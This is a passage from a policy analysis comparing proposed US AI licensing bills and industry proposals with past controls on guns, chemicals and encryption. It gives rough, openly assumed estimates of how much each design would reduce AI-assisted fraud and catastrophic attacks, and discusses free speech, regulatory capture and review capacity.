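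MacCarthy accepts that foreign companies and data centres are the real gap and proposes to close it by working with China, which already cooperates with the United States against online child abuse and scam centres. The US could offer access to its market in return for safety tests. Stout's objection to embargoes applies here too, since free downloads earn their publisher no revenue to threaten. But Moonshot also sells access to its models, so it would have revenue to lose.

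Chinese cooperation would change the result more than any American rule on hosts or clouds, because it would apply before the best open-weight models became public. China has its own reasons to worry about AI-assisted hacking and pandemics. It already makes companies wait for approval before they offer a chatbot to the public, so it could extend that system to publishing weights. But there is no public evidence that it plans to, and its developers have gained customers and prestige by publishing weights.

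## Proposed AI licensing laws, compared with the cases

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of the bills that would make frontier developers register, submit to tests or get permission before a release. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Even if the bills expire, lawmakers will probably keep considering these requirements, which differ widely in how much misuse they could prevent.

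### What the proposals would require

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, outlined a broad licence. It would cover companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. An independent body would issue the licences, according to the outline published by Blumenthal's office. Companies would have to register information about their models, test them before release and report incidents.

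The senators' 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), is narrower. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released such a model without complying, even as open weights, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

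That ban seems to depend on taking part in the tests, not on passing them. If so, a developer could cooperate fully, get a report that the model is very risky and still release it, and the bill would make testing compulsory without creating a licence. The department would, however, have to recommend a permanent system within 360 days, including any licensing requirements.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, would register AI developers and license the people who assess them. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to report their owners and contacts to the Commerce Department every year. Those that didn't could be fined $10,000 a day, ten times New York's penalty. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post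 on the forum LessWrong, calls the register the first federal one for frontier developers. As in New York, officials could not refuse to register a company because they thought it was unsafe.

The licence is for "independent verification organizations", private firms that would examine the largest developers' safeguards at least every six months. A firm that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. Penalties would include fines of up to $10 million a day for disobedience and prison for wilful violations. Developers could release a model without permission but might later have to withdraw it, an arrangement much like the one for British estate agents in the first section.

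The act defines a catastrophe much as the state laws do, but it adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of ways a model could contribute to one. That addition should cover a hacker who directs a model step by step, which New York's wording doesn't seem to cover.

Others want officials to decide whether a model can be released. Quartz reports that Anthropic asked Congress in June 2026 to give the government legal power to block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks. Developers would have to test their models and hire an independent evaluator. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

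Third Way, a centre-left think tank, made a similar proposal in August. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that a model that fails a mandatory review should not reach the public, and that defenders of critical infrastructure should get new models first. Sexton mainly objects that the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to judge, before a launch, whether to block the model.

Senate leaders were also discussing a federal power to block releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court.

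The national registers that McKernon and colleagues proposed would have limited power to exclude developers, because other companies would have to avoid unregistered frontier models. But officials could not refuse to register a developer that filled in the form.

| Proposal | Could officials stop a release? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Yes, by refusing a licence | An outline that preceded their 2025 bill |
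| S. 2938, 2025 | Only if the developer does not comply | No floor vote by mid-September 2026, when its sponsors were asking for one |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Only in an emergency | Sent to House committees on 23 July |
| Anthropic's proposal, 2026 | Yes | Not a bill |
| Third Way's proposal, 2026 | Yes | Not a bill |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks, 2026 | Yes, subject to court review | No published text by mid-September |
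| McKernon and colleagues' register, 2024 | Only an unregistered model | Not a bill |

LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), records the committee referral, and *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) gives the status of S. 2938. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so the cross-party sponsorship matters. But in September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax. Democrats have since won the House, which improves the chances of a stricter bill in 2027, although Trump could veto it.

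States' rights may be as large an obstacle. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. It would probably displace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so its register would largely replace existing duties instead of adding to them. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding state laws a "non-starter" when an earlier draft appeared, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

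Two other bills go beyond licensing. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The other would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N*.

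### Four designs

For estimating the effect on misuse, these proposals and the rules already tried reduce to four designs.

A register would only list developers and perhaps their models. Barring other companies from using unregistered models would encourage developers to register, but registering a model would not make it less useful to criminals.

A hosted-model licence would require permission to release a frontier model but exempt open weights. None of the bills described here would create one, but Congress would do so if it made the White House framework of August 2026 compulsory. The short-lived export rule of 2025 also exempted open weights.

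A licence with host duties would cover open-weight models as well. Sites such as Hugging Face would have to remove a model that failed its review, and cloud companies that run open-weight models for paying customers would have to add safeguards. MacCarthy's proposed ban comes closest to this. S. 2938 would cover the developer's release of open weights, but its published descriptions include no such duties for hosts.

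Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would apply to altered and compressed copies of a model, and even to new models trained largely on its answers, unless the secretary decides otherwise. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone with no connection to them who had already downloaded the weights could apparently keep using the model.

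User permits would give the public a model that refuses the riskiest requests, and give people who can show a legitimate need a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic already does this voluntarily with Mythos 5, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. In June, the Commerce Department's list of approved Mythos users briefly served as an official permit system. A law could require every developer of a hosted frontier model to make the same checks, so that an applicant refused by one company could not simply try another.

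### The designs beside guns, chemicals and software

| Control | Regulated actors | Ease of copying | Nearest substitute | Duration of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun permits | Every buyer | Low | Stolen, borrowed or out-of-state guns | Nine years or more |
| Canada's long-gun register | About two million owners | Low | Unregistered guns | No detectable effect |
| Closure of a methamphetamine supplier, 1995 | One company | None | The same ingredients in another form | 4 months for prices, about 18 for hospital admissions |
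| Rule on a cocaine chemical, 2006 | Chemical distributors | None | No close one | At least seven years, if the rule was the cause |
| Encryption export licence | Software companies | Very high | PGP | Most of the 1990s for casual users, little for determined ones |
| Order on printable gun files, 2013 | One publisher | Very high | Copies on other sites | Almost none |
| Gun-kit rules, 2022 | A few sellers, one dominant | Low | Printed guns | At least a year |
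| AI register only | A few dozen developers | Very high for open weights | The registered models themselves | Probably no direct effect |
| Hosted-model licence | A few dozen developers | Low unless someone steals the weights | Open-weight models | Perhaps 4 to 7 months per generation |
| Licence with host duties | Developers, hosting sites and clouds | Very high once published | Foreign clouds, torrents, home computers | Months for skilled groups, perhaps longer for others |
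| User permits | A few dozen developers, many users | Low, but users can share access | Open-weight models, borrowed accounts | Perhaps 4 to 7 months per generation |

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking. The lag for other dangerous abilities could be quite different.

Licensing hosted models looks most like closing the methamphetamine supplier. A few companies provide most of the supply, so the authorities could cut it sharply, but a good substitute would be available within months. The effect of the 2006 cocaine rule may have lasted longer because the rule also covered the nearest substitute. Exempting open-weight models would leave the nearest substitute for hosted models unregulated.

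Duties on model hosts are more like the rules on gun kits, which probably worked because many buyers wanted the easiest option. Permits for users resemble handgun permits, but a dishonest permit holder could use a model to answer questions for a hundred other people.

### Estimates for common fraud

The first section's formula, c × b × (1 − s), roughly estimates each effect from coverage (c), blocking (b) and substitution (s). Every input below is an assumption. The earlier evidence suggests which values are plausible, but nobody has measured them for AI as a whole.

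Criminals use both hosted and open-weight models for ordinary fraud, such as scam emails and fake dating profiles. The proportions are unknown, so c could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 for a register or a hosted-model licence. Host duties raise c to between 0.4 and 0.8 because they also cover open-weight models that run on commercial services. User permits would cover almost no fraud, because a scam email doesn't require a restricted capability.

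The values of b include only what a law would add to companies' present safeguards. A register doesn't name users, so it gets 0 to 0.01. Both licences get 0.05 to 0.3, because the main American developers already have safeguards and a request for a scam email can look like ordinary business writing. User permits get 0.1 to 0.6. Checking identities should stop more people than filtering requests does, but the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found show that many people could still get past the checks.

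Fraudsters have many substitutes because open-weight models can write convincing emails, so s is 0.9 to 0.99 unless the rule also covers model hosts and cloud providers. If it does, s might fall to between 0.7 and 0.95 because some casual misusers would give up, just as most people in the 1990s never replaced their browser's weak encryption.

In the tables, each cell gives the input for the low estimate and then for the high one.

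| Design | c | b | s | Reduction in fraud using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register only | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.9 | 0 to 0.06% |
| Hosted-model licence | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.05 / 0.3 | 0.99 / 0.9 | 0.01% to 1.8% |
| Licence with host duties | 0.4 / 0.8 | 0.05 / 0.3 | 0.95 / 0.7 | 0.1% to 7.2% |
| User permits | 0 / 0.05 | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.99 / 0.9 | 0 to 0.3% |

The highest figure comes from:

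0.8 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.072, or 7.2%

Fraud is so common that cutting it by even a few per cent would spare many people. But only the licence with duties for hosts has much chance of doing that, and it would also be the hardest to enforce.

### Estimates for a catastrophic attack

Some rare attacks could kill thousands of people and require a model's most advanced abilities. For these attacks, c is higher because the best models are hosted. It is 0.5 to 0.9 for most of the designs and slightly more with host duties. The values of b stay the same. Requests about pathogens are easier to recognise than requests for scam emails, but the people making them are probably better at disguise, and it is unclear which difference matters more.

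The range for s has to be wide. If attackers can wait a few months for an open-weight model to catch up, nearly all of them will find a substitute, so the low estimate uses 0.95. The high estimate uses 0.5, which assumes that half of them give up, get caught or find that defenders have used the delay to protect their targets. Duties on hosts might lower the 0.5 only slightly, to 0.4, because a capable group can rent computers abroad.

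| Design | c | b | s | Reduction in chance of an attack using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register only | 0.5 / 0.9 | 0 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.5 | 0 to 0.5% |
| Hosted-model licence | 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.05 / 0.3 | 0.95 / 0.5 | 0.1% to 14% |
| Licence with host duties | 0.6 / 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.3 | 0.95 / 0.4 | 0.2% to 17% |
| User permits | 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.95 / 0.5 | 0.3% to 27% |

User permits do best against catastrophic attacks but almost worst against fraud. They apply only to the few abilities that matter for a catastrophe, and they check the person who might attack, as a handgun permit does.

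User permits would save an average of 2.5 to 270 lives a year under the first section's hypothetical risk, which averages 1,000 deaths a year. Saving 270 lives a year could easily justify a new agency, but saving 2.5 hardly would.

Most of this hundredfold range comes from substitution. Starting from the high estimate for user permits, changing one input at a time to its low-estimate value gives:

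| Input changed | New reduction |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| c, from 0.9 to 0.5 | 15% |
| b, from 0.6 to 0.1 | 4.5% |
| s, from 0.5 to 0.95 | 2.7% |

Substitution also matters most when either licence is used against a catastrophic attack. When a licence with host duties is used against fraud, b and s matter equally. A register's problem is b, because it blocks hardly anyone. For permits used against fraud, the problem is c.

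These results depend on the ranges chosen. Someone who thinks open-weight models will stay years behind in biology would use a much lower s and get larger reductions from both hosted-model licences and user permits. The inputs also affect one another. If a licence made hosted models very restrictive, more criminals would start with open-weight ones, so a higher b could lead to a lower c.

Before deciding, regulators could narrow the range for s by giving the same dangerous task to the new model and the best open-weight ones, much as Anthropic did with the technique that Amazon reported. A licence that restricted only abilities without a close substitute would be less burdensome and keep most of the benefit.

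### Free speech and official discretion

The encryption cases did not settle whether a government can require a licence to release software. The judges who sided with Bernstein in 1999 objected chiefly to officials' almost unlimited discretion. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case on film censorship, officials who license speech must decide quickly, a court must review the decision promptly, and the government must carry the burden of proof.

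The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders meet some of these conditions. The secretary would have to give reasons, publish final orders with any necessary redactions, and decide a developer's appeal within 30 days. At the appeal hearing, the secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order.

This act is weakest on court review. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges until the secretary made it final. The licence requirement on Fable lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this act could end before any judge had considered whether the facts justified it.

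No court has settled whether model weights count as speech. Programmers can read source code and learn from it. Researchers do study weights, but the trillions of numbers in them mean almost nothing to a reader. An order to delete a published file looks more like censorship than rules for a hosted service or its riskiest functions do. Those rules are probably easier to defend because they govern what a company does for its customers.

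The act would also stop the president from using other powers to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to use this procedure, and a developer could sue if they tried another. But the June letter to Anthropic gave a different reason, the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models. An administration that gave such a reason might still be able to use export controls.

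### Small developers and capture by large ones

Tests, lawyers and security staff cost much the same whatever a company's size, so a licence could protect large developers from competition. The usual response is to exempt small firms. The FRONTIER Act requires outside verification only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, thresholds that no ordinary start-up will reach.

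However, exemptions lower c. The act's register covers only companies that pass both a revenue test and a spending test, so a laboratory that spent billions but sold nothing would not have to register. Anthropic's proposal would cover that laboratory, because passing either test is enough. Officials could raise the act's thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend it to an efficient model like DeepSeek-R1, which used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

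The industry might also come to control its regulators, so the 2023 framework included strict conflict-of-interest rules. Sexton warns that private assessors could become rubber stamps because the developers they examine would pay them. The FRONTIER Act would also shield licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes unless the assessors caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct, which would remove one reason for them to be careful.

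The act's supporters can reply that an assessor would have to prove its independence to get a licence. It could lose that licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe and it had not recommended an adequate fix. Congress would also get a yearly report on whether the assessors were still independent. These rules would help, but a firm with only five or six possible clients would still be reluctant to offend one.

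### Slow reviews and too few assessors

Developers release new models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to approve a product. Sexton raises this as a drawback of having a government agency decide. A slow review would also hold back people who use AI to repair software or treat patients.

To limit misuse, a review needs to finish before an equally capable open-weight model appears. If the review took eight months and such a model appeared after six, criminals would have an unprotected model while the public was still waiting for the one with safeguards. A 30-day deadline would avoid this in most cases. The informal review of GPT-5.6 took about six weeks from the first demonstration to full clearance, so a deadline of roughly that length seems feasible. Giving trusted defenders early access would reduce the harm from delay.

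A review also needs people who can do it. CAISI, the government's testing body, has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton wants Congress to raise to at least $100 million. Suppose CAISI had to vet 20 models a year, which is an invented but plausible number. Its present budget would allow $750,000 per model, and a $100 million budget would allow $5 million. According to Anthropic, testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 alone before its launch and still missed the flaw that Amazon found.

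Private assessors could add capacity, although Sexton expects them to have more trouble getting classified information about threats. The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage of assessors by delaying the duty to hire one until up to a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first assessor with room for a client. If no firm qualified, the duty would never begin, and the largest developers could keep releasing models that no licensed assessor had examined. The act's other duties and the secretary's emergency powers would still apply.
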